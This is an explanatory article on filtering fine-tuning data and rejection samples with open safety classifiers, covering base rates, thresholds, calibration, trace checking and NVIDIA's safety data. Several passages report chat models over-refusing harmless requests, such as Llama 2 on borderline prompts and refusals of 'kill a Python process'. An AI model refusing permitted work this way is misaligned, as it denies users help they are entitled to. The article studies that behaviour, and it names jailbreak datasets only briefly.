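# Filtering Fine-Tuning Data and Rejection Samples with Open Safety Classifiers

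## Guard models, fine-tuning data and the four kinds of example

Guard models are classifiers that label messages to or from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Most are language models that a developer has fine-tuned for this task and released with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Developers first used them to screen live conversations and now also use them to filter training data. Some developers delete every example that a guard model flags. Others have a model write several answers to the same question and train only on the answers that the guard model labels safe.

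### How a chat model is made

A chat model begins as a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of open models from Meta that were pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts, pair each with a response they would like to see, and train the model to reproduce the responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only the response tokens count toward the loss (the error that training tries to reduce). Touvron and colleagues set the loss to zero on every token of the user's prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open training recipe, does the same on a much larger scale. Its SFT set has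 9.01 million samples, and 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens count toward the loss. The model therefore learns to write responses like the ones in the data, but not the prompts, so an example that pairs a hateful question with a calm refusal trains it to refuse.

After SFT, developers train the model on judgments of its own output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, that check can replace the reward model. *Rufus-Air* has seven stages after SFT, ending with RLHF.

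### Where the examples come from, and how unsafe ones get in

People can write SFT data by hand. For Llama 2, annotators wrote both the prompts and the responses, and Meta stopped at 27,540 examples because tens of thousands of good ones seemed to be enough. Developers who want millions of examples turn to user logs and other models. *Olmo 3* (2025) takes some of its prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and replaces answers by older models with answers by GPT-4.1. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used open SFT datasets of about a million examples each. One of them, the Tulu 3 mix, combines real user requests and older instruction data with prompts that GPT-4o wrote to fill gaps, including gaps in safety. The other, SmolTalk, relies heavily on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote. Developers also reuse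 datasets. *Motif 3* (2026) builds its SFT set mainly from the existing Nemotron datasets, so whatever those contain can pass into the new model.

Unsafe responses arrive by each of these routes. Chat logs contain them because some users make harmful requests and some chatbots comply. *WildChat* (2024) reports that at least one of two classifiers judged 10.46 percent of user turns and 6.58 percent of chatbot turns toxic, and most of the toxic user turns were sexual. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports lower rates in 142,808 conversations that users had chosen to publish. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 percent of user turns and 3.2 percent of chatbot turns there, compared with 6.05 and 5.18 percent in WildChat. People probably do not publish their worst conversations, so this is weak evidence that chatbots have become safer. More toxic users also tended to get more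 toxic replies on all five platforms in *ShareChat* (rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.66).

The safety of synthetic responses depends on the model that writes them. Meta's annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke Llama 2 and compared two responses to each. Both responses were unsafe in 35 percent of cases and exactly one was unsafe in 18 percent, so about 44 percent of all the responses were unsafe. A developer who had sampled SFT data from those models on those prompts would have collected a similar share of unsafe answers.

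*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on a limited set of harmful examples can significantly undermine a model's safety training. But someone had picked those examples for that purpose, so it is harder to say how much a few stray harmful examples matter among a million ordinary ones.

### Four numbers for judging a filter

A guard model takes a conversation and a written list of harm categories and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", usually with the category. It labels some safe content as unsafe and some unsafe content as safe, and four numbers describe how these errors affect a dataset.

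If 20 of 1,000 examples are truly unsafe, the base rate, which is the share of unsafe examples before filtering, is 2 percent. A guard model might flag 16 of the 20 unsafe examples and 49 of the 980 safe ones.

- **Recall** is the share of unsafe examples that it flags: 16 of 20, or 80 percent.
- **False positive rate** is the share of safe examples that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged examples that are truly unsafe: 16 of 65, or about 25 percent.

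A developer who deletes everything flagged removes 65 examples, three quarters of them harmless, and leaves 4 unsafe ones behind. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, the general rule is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Precision therefore depends on the data as much as on the classifier. If 500 of 1,000 examples are unsafe, the same guard model flags 400 unsafe examples and 25 safe ones, for a precision of 94 percent.

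Ordinary SFT data looks like the first case. Djuhera and colleagues ran Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, over both of their datasets, and it flagged 2.6 percent of the Tulu 3 mix and 0.9 percent of SmolTalk. They judged most of the flagged examples benign, including a piece of medical advice and a request for help programming a casino-style game, which the guard model had labeled as non-violent crime. They did not measure precision, so "most" is an impression from reading examples, but it is what the formula predicts at such a low base rate.

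### Four kinds of example

A training example has a prompt and a response, and either can be unsafe, which gives four kinds of example. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) sorted chatbot exchanges in the same way, by whether the query was toxic and whether the reply was. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) trained one model to classify the user's prompt and the assistant's response as separate tasks. The table illustrates the four kinds with cases from Touvron and colleagues and from Inan and colleagues.

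| | Safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompt** | Ordinary help. A user wants a poem for memorising the first ten elements and gets one. | Harm nobody asked for. A user wonders how to buy a tiger in America, and the reply is to steal one from a zoo. |
| **Harmful prompt** | Refusal. A user wants a scam email, and the model declines and explains why. | Compliance. A user wants a scam email, and the model writes it. |

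The refusals in the lower left are valuable training data because they show a model in SFT how to respond to a harmful prompt. Meta had annotators write such pairs. Touvron and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples while holding some 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed. Safety scores rose markedly and helpfulness scores stayed level, though the scores came from Meta's own reward models. The added safety data also led to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It was rare on ordinary prompts (about 0.05 percent) but much more common on 210 borderline prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

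A filter's effect therefore depends on which half of the example the guard model classifies. Dropping every example with a harmful prompt removes the bottom row, both compliant answers and refusals, but keeps the unsafe advice to steal a tiger. Dropping every example with an unsafe response removes the right-hand column and keeps the refusals. Dropping an example when the model flags either half leaves only ordinary help.

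The labelled data behind Llama Guard gives a sense of how far the first two rules can diverge. Of its 13,997 prompt-response pairs, 6,769 had an unsafe prompt and 7,447 had an unsafe response. Even if every harmful prompt had drawn an unsafe response, 678 unsafe responses would be left over, and those must have followed harmless prompts. A perfect prompt filter would keep all of them. (The pairs came from adversarial prompts, so ordinary data will have different proportions.)

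Some developers use a guard model to find harmful examples and then keep them. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), a guard model flags about 5 percent of the data as unsafe. The pipeline sends these samples to a conventional translation service because language models often refuse to translate such text. The samples stay in the training set so that the model learns to refuse in the new language too.

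### Stripping a dataset and sampling afresh

Developers use the guard model's verdict in two ways. The simpler is to filter a fixed dataset of existing prompts and responses. The guard model labels the examples, and the developer deletes those it flags. Deleting an example removes both its prompt and its response, so the dataset loses any harmful prompt whose only recorded response was compliant.

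Rejection sampling starts from prompts alone. A model writes several responses to each prompt, the guard model tests them, and the developer fine-tunes on those that pass. A failed response wastes some computation, but the prompt still yields training data if another response passes. How likely this is depends on the acceptance rate, α, the probability that one sampled response to a given prompt passes the guard model. A harmless question may have an α close to 1, but a hard prompt, to which the model usually or always gives an unsafe response, has an α near 0 and may yield nothing to train on.

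Harmful prompts look like contamination to a developer who is filtering a dataset. Safety rejection sampling needs them, however, because the aim is to pair them with good refusals to make training examples.

### History up to 2023

Researchers were filtering dialogue data for safety before today's guard models existed. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook trained chatbots on Reddit conversations. For one model, they dropped every example in which a safety classifier flagged the context or the reply, which left 70 percent of the pretraining data. A classifier then flagged 5.8 percent of that model's replies to Reddit conversations, compared with 15.9 percent for a model trained on all the data.

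Xu and colleagues nevertheless warned against relying on clean training data alone. A model trained this way, they wrote, "would not know how to answer hostile out-of-domain inputs", and because their models often copied from the input, it might just repeat an insult. People are also ruder to chatbots than to each other. Xu and colleagues instead kept the offensive context and replaced the reply with a change of subject ("How about we talk about Paddleboarding?").

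The evidence for the warning was weaker than the argument for it. In small models, after a round of fine-tuning on cleaner dialogue, a classifier flagged 6.8 percent of the filtered model's replies. For the model with replaced replies, the rate was 13.2 percent at first and fell to 0.2 percent only when the fine-tuning mix contained many change-of-subject examples. A toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag a change of subject, so part of that drop reflects how often the model changed the subject. Human judges rated larger models on 180 dialogues in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They found 55.0 percent of the unfiltered base model's replies acceptable, against 75.6 percent after fine-tuning on replaced replies. The figure was 52.8 percent for DialoGPT, a Microsoft model whose developers had removed offensive forums from its training data. That fits the warning, but DialoGPT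 differed from the base model in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues did not report human ratings of their own filtered models on these dialogues.

Google's LaMDA used one classifier to filter both its fine-tuning data and its candidate replies. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, fine-tuned the chatbot to rate replies, including its own. In conversation, it discarded candidates with a low safety rating and picked the best of the rest. The team also used the ratings to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, and fine-tuned on the 800,000 that passed. They report significant gains in safety and quality. But the ratings also covered whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting, so the counts don't show how much of the discarded text was unsafe.

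*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), on Meta's BlenderBot 3, describes replacing unsafe bot messages in the logs with a stock safe reply. This reply came up so often in training that the model had difficulty linking it to the right inputs. The paper proposes training the model not to use it in safe conversations.

In July 2023, Llama 2 brought rejection sampling into the safety training of a major open model. Touvron and colleagues sampled K answers to each prompt, including adversarial prompts, scored them with a reward model, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer. Unlike a guard model's pass-or-fail test, this method keeps one answer for every prompt, even when all K are unsafe.

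In a later reinforcement stage they did use a cutoff, treating a response as unsafe when its safety score fell below 0.15. On their own test data, the cutoff had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so it missed 45 percent of the unsafe responses. The precision was high largely because about 44 percent of the responses in that data were unsafe. By the formula above, a classifier with the same error rates would have a precision of only about 17 percent on a dataset where 2 percent of responses are unsafe.

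Llama Guard followed in December 2023. Earlier open safety classifiers, including the one from Facebook's ParlAI toolkit that Xu and colleagues had used, mostly detected offensive language. Llama Guard's categories also covered criminal planning, weapons, drugs and self-harm. Inan and colleagues compared it with commercial moderation tools that each had a fixed policy and were available only through a paid or rate-limited interface. Llama Guard took its list of categories as part of the input, so users could edit the list, and Meta released the weights. Inan and colleagues presented it as a safeguard for live conversations, but developers who downloaded the weights could also run it over a million stored training examples.

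## How a guard model reaches a keep-or-drop decision

A guard model outputs only a probability that a piece of text is unsafe, but a developer filtering a dataset needs to decide whether to keep or drop each example. The developer chooses which part of the example to classify, which harm categories to list, and the probability above which to drop it.

### From conversation to score

Llama Guard (Inan et al.) is the easiest guard model to follow, and most later ones work in much the same way. Its input is a single block of text with four parts: an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the assistant's, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. Llama Guard continues this text one token at a time, like any language model. Its first token is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the codes of the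 violated categories. For the tiger conversation in the table above, the correct output is "safe" when classifying the user's question and "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning when classifying the reply.

Before it writes a token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.93 and "safe" 0.06, with the remaining 0.01 spread over irrelevant tokens. The developer can turn this into a score between 0 and 1:

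p = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)) = 0.93 / 0.99 ≈ 0.94.

Finally, the developer compares p with a threshold t, dropping the example if p is at least t and keeping it otherwise. A developer who reads only the first word of the output is in effect using a threshold of 0.5, since the model normally writes the likelier of the two tokens.

Llama Guard's decision depends on the category list as well as the conversation. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the correct label to "safe". This taught the model to answer "safe" when nothing on the list is violated, so its label for the same reply can change with the list. A developer can list a single category to get a separate score for it, or add a new category by describing it, with or without a few examples.

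The descriptions contain some surprising rules. For example, when a user hints at self-harm, Llama Guard's self-harm category counts any reply without links to health resources as unsafe, even if the reply is entirely supportive. A developer who filters with the default list is therefore instructing the filter to drop supportive replies that lack a link. Because dropping them follows the policy, a test that uses the same policy would not count them as false positives.

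### Prompt harm, response harm and refusal

In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a guard model that reads a prompt and a response and labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. They added the refusal label because over-refusal can't be detected from the other two. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a correct answer and a refusal to give instructions for violence are both harmless responses. A filter that checks only for harmful responses keeps both, and training on the refusal teaches the model to turn down harmless requests.

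With all three labels, a developer can drop unsafe responses, keep refusals of harmful prompts, and drop refusals of harmless ones. A single safe-or-unsafe label is not enough to apply this rule.

Rao and colleagues tested whether older guard models could stand in for a refusal detector by counting every "safe" response as a refusal. They measured this with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

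F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Counting Llama Guard 2's "safe" label as a refusal gave an F1 of 64.1 percent on a set of responses to borderline prompts. A simple search for refusal phrases scored 71.0 percent, and WildGuard scored 92.8 percent. Llama Guard 2 did much better on harmful prompts alone, at 85.0 percent, because most safe responses to harmful prompts are refusals.

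People also agree more on some of the three labels than on others. Three annotators labeled each item in WildGuard's test set, and the paper reports their agreement as Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. Some of what looks like guard error on response harm, the label a data filter relies on most, is probably disagreement between people.

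A response label is also less useful if it depends on the prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching each of 250 safe responses first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and asking several guard models to classify the response. The labels should rarely have changed, since the responses were the same. But with the unsafe prompt, the share labeled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 13 for Llama Guard 4. The rise was close to zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and responses.

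This is a serious problem for data filtering because a developer who means to drop only unsafe responses may also lose many of the refusals that the model needs to learn from. But the size of the effect on real data is uncertain. Swapping prompts can produce mismatched prompts and responses, while a natural refusal refers to the request it answers, which probably makes it easier to classify.

### The open guard models of 2025 and 2026

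Developers can now choose among many open guard models. Four recent ones show how much they differ.

Llama Guard 4 is Meta's successor to the model described above. Meta's model card, copied in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, describes a 12-billion-parameter classifier that takes text and images as input and labels either prompts or responses. The classifier's categories follow a hazard taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

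Qwen3Guard, which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, assigns one of three labels: safe, unsafe, or "controversial" for content whose label depends on context or policy (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Developers can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find controversial examples, the team trained two classifiers on half of the data, varying the proportion of safe examples to make one strict and the other loose. They then ran both on the other half and labeled the examples on which the classifiers disagreed as controversial.

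OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy written by the developer instead of a fixed set of categories. It reads the policy and the content, reasons in text, and then gives a verdict. The developer can read this reasoning and can revise the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary classifiers, which aren't given the policy and have to infer it from labeled examples. Llama Guard is between the two, since it reads a list of categories but was also trained on labels.

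*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a model with 4 billion parameters that can give labels directly or reason first. It has a default list of categories but also accepts a custom policy. NVIDIA released the training data along with the weights.

| | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard | Nemotron 3.5 |
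|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parameters** | 12 billion | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | about 20 or 120 billion | 4 billion |
| **Categories** | MLCommons hazards | 9, one of them for prompts only | whatever the policy contains | 24 in the default prompt |
| **Languages** | English and 7 others | 119 languages and dialects | no published test of classification by language | 12 |
| **Custom policy** | editable category list | strict or loose mode | any written policy | any written policy or category list |
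| **Refusal label** | no | yes | only if the policy asks for one | not in the default output |
| **Mean F1, English responses** | 0.73 | 0.86 | not tested | 0.83 |

The F1 scores in the last row are averages over three public test sets in Singh and colleagues. Qwen3Guard scores highest on text, and Nemotron 3.5 is close behind and also handles images. Reasoning raised Nemotron 3.5's F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 on a custom policy for a game developer but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on one for a film company.

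The most demanding published test of gpt-oss-safeguard gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the human label under every policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy of 46.3 percent for the larger model and 43.6 percent for the smaller one, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user prompts, the smaller model had an F1 of 79.9 percent. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every item takes a lot of computation, which matters for a dataset of a million examples.

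The model card for Llama Guard 4 is unusual because it gives recall and false positive rate separately. On Meta's test set, as NVIDIA reproduces it, the model caught 69 percent of unsafe English responses and flagged 11 percent of safe ones. In the seven other languages, it caught only 43 percent, with a false positive rate of 3 percent. A developer who filtered a multilingual dataset with Llama Guard 4 would therefore remove a larger share of the unsafe responses in English than in the other languages.

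The Qwen Team reports a mean F1 of 90.0 percent for its largest model on seven sets of English prompts, against 85.8 percent for WildGuard, but this average uses whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each set. A developer with a new dataset has no correct labels to compare the modes against and has to pick one in advance. With one mode throughout, the mean is about 86 percent, practically a tie with WildGuard. Switching from strict to loose mode raises F1 on ToxicChat from 68.9 to 82.8 percent but lowers it on Aegis, a stricter set, from 91.4 to 76.0 percent. The lead is more solid for responses, where strict mode alone averages 83.6 percent, against 79.9 percent for WildGuard.

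Rankings also change with the test. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) compared guard models in pairs over 51 test settings, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard won 64.0 percent of its comparisons while the largest Qwen3Guard won 58.2 percent. *Exstill* (2026) ranks the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard above the same gpt-oss-safeguard model on F1. *Exstill* also introduces a guard model that comes within one F1 point of that Qwen3Guard but flags only 9.8 percent of harmless test items, less than half as many as Qwen3Guard flags. For data filtering, that difference in false positives matters much more than one point of F1.

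No taxonomy is neutral either. Qwen3Guard has categories for copyright violation and politically sensitive falsehoods, and Nemotron 3.5 has categories for profanity and unauthorized advice. Some newer guard models give developers more control over the categories. *TRACE* (2026), for example, describes YuFeng-XGuard, also from Alibaba, which accepts user-defined ones.

### What a score of 0.9 means

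Scores are most useful when they are calibrated, meaning that among examples with a score of 0.9, about 90 percent really are unsafe. A developer could then derive the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Suppose that keeping an unsafe example is k times as bad as losing a safe one. Dropping an example with score p carries an expected cost of 1 − p, and keeping it carries an expected cost of kp, so the developer should drop it when

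p > 1 / (k + 1).

If keeping an unsafe example is 19 times as bad as dropping a safe one, the threshold for dropping an example is a 0.05 probability that it is unsafe. If the guard model's scores are not calibrated, the same threshold could be far too strict or too lax.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the guard model's verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of examples in each bin:

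ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of examples in bin b and N is the total. If a guard model is 95 percent confident about 100 examples and right about 80 of them, that bin has a gap of 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

Lek and colleagues built a guard model called LLaDA-Guard that reaches its score in a different way. It uses a masked diffusion model, a kind of language model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA-Guard hides some words of the response and measures how well it can restore them when told that the response is unsafe, and then when told that it is safe. The difference between the two log-probabilities is

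s = log P(response | prompt, unsafe) − log P(response | prompt, safe),

and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) converts it into a probability. The idea is that the model has to account for the whole response and cannot base its verdict on one alarming phrase. The cost is extra computation, since the standard setting uses three random maskings for each label.

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over seven test sets, at 0.0875. The older Llama Guard 3 came second at 0.0951. WildGuard scored 0.1091, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.1274, and the largest Qwen3Guard scored 0.1384.

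This is a real improvement, but the comparison overstates it for someone filtering responses. Four of the seven sets contain only prompts, and most of the gap comes from them. On the three response sets, average ECE is about 0.070 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.089 for Qwen3Guard, and Qwen3Guard was better calibrated on one of the three. Lek and colleagues also ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode. On test sets with lenient labels, strict mode produces confident "unsafe" verdicts that are scored as wrong, so part of Qwen3Guard's ECE probably reflects a difference in policy.

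Calibration is separate from the ability to rank examples. A guard model may almost always score unsafe examples higher than safe ones and still put nearly all its scores on the same side of 0.5. On one response set, Lek and colleagues measured an area under the precision-recall curve of 91 percent for the smallest ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, which means it ranked the examples well. Its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 26 percent, but a much lower threshold would have made it a decent filter.

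A developer can often correct overconfident or underconfident scores with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This changes the confidence but not the order of the examples. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that temperature scaling cut one guard model's expected calibration error from 4.3 to 1.5 percent.

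The same paper found that guard models that reason before their verdict leave a developer almost no room to adjust the threshold. Of the reasoning model's scores, 99.8 percent were practically 0 or 1, presumably because the model had already settled on a verdict in its reasoning before writing it. With the false positive rate capped at 1 percent, the reasoning model kept about a tenth of its recall. The test used models that read both images and text, but gpt-oss-safeguard may well have the same problem.

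Thresholds tuned on one dataset also work poorly on others. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a rule that lets a guard model decide a case only if its confidence passes a threshold, and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model. The guard model had to decide at least 80 percent of cases in the tuning data. At the same threshold, without special training for calibration, it decided only 34 to 42 percent of cases on three other test sets. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) also found that guard models give different scores to paraphrases of the same reply, and that smaller models are less consistent.

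### The answer, the reasoning trace or both

SFT data from a reasoning model usually contains a long reasoning trace as well as an answer, and the developer trains on both. The guard model can classify only the answer, or both the answer and the trace.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, first compared four automatic evaluators with human labels to decide which to trust on such outputs. Six reasoning models responded to 60 harmful requests from StrongReject, a standard test set, producing 360 responses. People labeled each one safe, unsafe or unsure, and the team discarded the unsure cases, leaving 272 for the comparison.

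| Evaluator | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 70.2% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama Guard | 88.2% | 86.1% |

Llama Guard was clearly the best, though it got about 32 of the 272 wrong. The test was also easier than real filtering, because almost a quarter of the responses had been removed as too ambiguous for people to label.

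Jiang and colleagues then split each output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models into its trace and its answer and ran Llama Guard on each part. They did this with responses to StrongReject and to WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise harmful requests.

| | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace, safe answer | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% |
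| Unsafe trace, unsafe answer | 34.8% | 36.5% |

A filter that checks only the answer would keep 63.5 percent of the StrongReject outputs. More than a third of those, or 22.4 percent of all StrongReject outputs, have an unsafe trace that the new model would learn to reproduce. A filter that checks only the trace would let through unsafe answers, most visibly on WildJailbreak, where 6.5 percent of outputs pair a safe trace with an unsafe answer. To avoid both problems, a developer has to check the trace and the answer, which would leave 41.1 percent of the StrongReject outputs.

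All the labels in this second table came from Llama Guard, and there is good reason to doubt guard models on traces. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Shield*, had three experts label 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial reasoning models. They tested six moderation tools and published results for three of the reasoning models. Every tool did worse on traces than on answers. On outputs from Grok 3, for example, F1 fell from 44.7 to 29.3 percent for Llama Guard 4 and from 67.3 to 53.4 percent for WildGuard. Traces are long and often change direction, and a guard model can miss a harmful step in the middle when the conclusion is safe. If Llama Guard missed such steps in the R1 traces, 22.4 percent is an underestimate. It could also be too high if Llama Guard flagged traces that only discuss why a request is dangerous.

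Llama Guard's 88.2 percent accuracy is hard to reconcile with these low scores. Differences in the requests may explain part of the discrepancy, since StrongReject consists of blatant violations while Li and colleagues drew on four broader datasets. Llama Guard 4 also did poorly on the answers in their data (F1 between 35 and 45 percent), which suggests that their experts applied a different standard of harm than Meta's categories do.

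Training guard models on reasoning traces seems to help, though the two results here come from the developers' own tests. The Qwen Team included outputs from reasoning models in Qwen3Guard's training data. On the team's hand-labeled test of reasoning outputs, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 84.0 percent in strict mode, compared with 71.4 percent for WildGuard and 59.3 percent for Llama Guard 4. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,000 labeled traces and reached 91.8 percent on their own benchmark.

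Long inputs can also cause errors. Lek and colleagues added harmless filler to prompts and varied the position of the harmful phrase. Several guard models became much less accurate when the phrase came early in a long text. Guard models may similarly miss harm near the start of a long trace.

Checking more parts also produces more false alarms. If a guard model wrongly flags 2 percent of safe traces and 2 percent of safe answers, and the errors are independent, a filter that requires both to pass will drop 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent, of the fully safe examples. The loss grows with the number of turns in a conversation. Qwen3Guard labels only the latest message from the user or the assistant, so a developer has to run it once for every assistant turn, and a single false alarm can remove the whole conversation.

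### What the filter removes at a low base rate

Suppose a developer has 100,000 examples, of which 0.5 percent are unsafe. That makes 500 unsafe examples and 99,500 safe ones. The guard model has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, which would be a very good result on most public tests. It flags

- 0.90 × 500 = 450 unsafe examples, and
- 0.02 × 99,500 = 1,990 safe examples.

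The filter removes 2,440 examples, of which 450 are unsafe and 1,990 are harmless, so its precision is about 18 percent. Another 50 unsafe examples stay in the dataset, but the share of unsafe examples still falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,950, which is what the developer wanted.

The same guard model would have an F1 of about 94 percent on a test set that is half unsafe, but its F1 on this dataset is about 31 percent. Guard model developers usually report results on test sets with a large share of unsafe content, so their scores are a poor guide to precision on ordinary training data.

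The developer can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. The middle row of the table below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Unsafe removed | Safe removed | Precision | Unsafe left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.4% | 350 | 398 | 47% | 150 |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 450 | 1,990 | 18% | 50 |
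| Low | 97% | 6% | 485 | 5,970 | 8% | 15 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes 100 more unsafe examples but also 1,592 more safe ones, or about 16 for each unsafe example. Lowering it again, from middle to low, removes only 35 more unsafe examples and 3,980 more safe ones, or about 114 for each. The ratio rises because the higher thresholds already remove the unsafe examples that are easiest to identify. Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how much damage a few unsafe examples do and how useful the lost safe examples were, which in turn depends on the topics guard models tend to flag by mistake.

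This trade-off differs between guard models at their default settings. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested several on the same items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of the unsafe items and flagged 4.8 percent of the safe ones, while WildGuard missed 10.9 percent and flagged 13.1 percent. At those rates, Llama Guard 3 would remove about 4,800 safe examples from the dataset above, and WildGuard would remove about 13,000.

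Those figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary data, because safety benchmarks include many harmless items that resemble harmful ones. Llama Guard 2 flagged less than 3 percent of examples in the two SFT datasets that Djuhera and colleagues checked, so its false positive rate on them cannot have been much higher.

A second guard model can recover some of the lost examples. OpenAI similarly screens content in its products with small, fast classifiers that pick out possible cases and a slower reasoning model that reviews them. In the example, the slower model would read only 2,440 examples. If it confirmed 95 percent of the unsafe ones and cleared 80 percent of the safe ones, the developer would remove about 428 unsafe examples and 398 safe ones. The high threshold in the table also removes 398 safe examples but only 350 unsafe ones. The real gain would be smaller, since guard models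 trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

The base rate also changes what a score means. LLaDA-Guard's conversion from s to p assumes that safe and unsafe text are equally common, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that the example is unsafe. In a dataset where unsafe examples are outnumbered 199 to 1, the correct odds are 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4 percent. The score would have to reach 0.995 before the example was as likely to be unsafe as safe. Other guard models have no such stated assumption, but their scores still depend on the mix of safe and unsafe examples in their training data. About half of Llama Guard's training responses were unsafe, and the Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples made its classifier more permissive. Someone who applies the cost formula above to raw scores will therefore delete far more than intended,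 even if the guard model was perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set.

The developer can check precision fairly easily by reading a few hundred of the flagged examples. Recall is much harder to check. With 50 unsafe examples left among 97,560 unflagged ones, a random sample of 1,000 would contain at least one of them only about 40 percent of the time.

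## Filtering instruction and synthetic data in open training pipelines

Developers who generate new responses can lower the share of unsafe ones by prompting the generating model to answer safely, then use a guard model to catch those that remain. NVIDIA has described this sequence for three of its open Nemotron models. Each successive pipeline adds more control over how the responses are written, and all three use the guard model as the last step.

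### NVIDIA's safety data

For Nemotron Nano 2, released in 2025, NVIDIA took harmful and harmless prompts from four public safety datasets. It generated responses with DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, using a prompt intended to keep them safe, then used guard models to check that they were safe. The safety subset made up about 2,000 of the roughly 11.5 million examples in the SFT set.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a more elaborate version with the same four sources. Nemotron Content Safety v2 and Gretel Safety Alignment v1 supply prompts on harmful subjects. Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K supply common jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. NVIDIA balances these with safe prompts from Nemotron Content Safety v2.

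The team puts each unsafe prompt inside a "safe prompt wrapper", a template that steers the generating model toward a good refusal. The template depends on the subject. For self-harm, it encourages the model to point the user to a suicide prevention helpline. A content-safety classifier then filters the responses. Mentioning the helpline probably also means fewer responses are discarded at this step, because a guard model with a rule like Llama Guard's would flag a supportive reply that offered no such resource.

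The SFT set for Nemotron 3 Nano has about 18 million examples. NVIDIA gives no count in its description of the safety data, but a count alone would not show how much the data mattered. The team repeats small datasets many times during training and large ones only a few times, so a few thousand safety examples can have a disproportionate influence.

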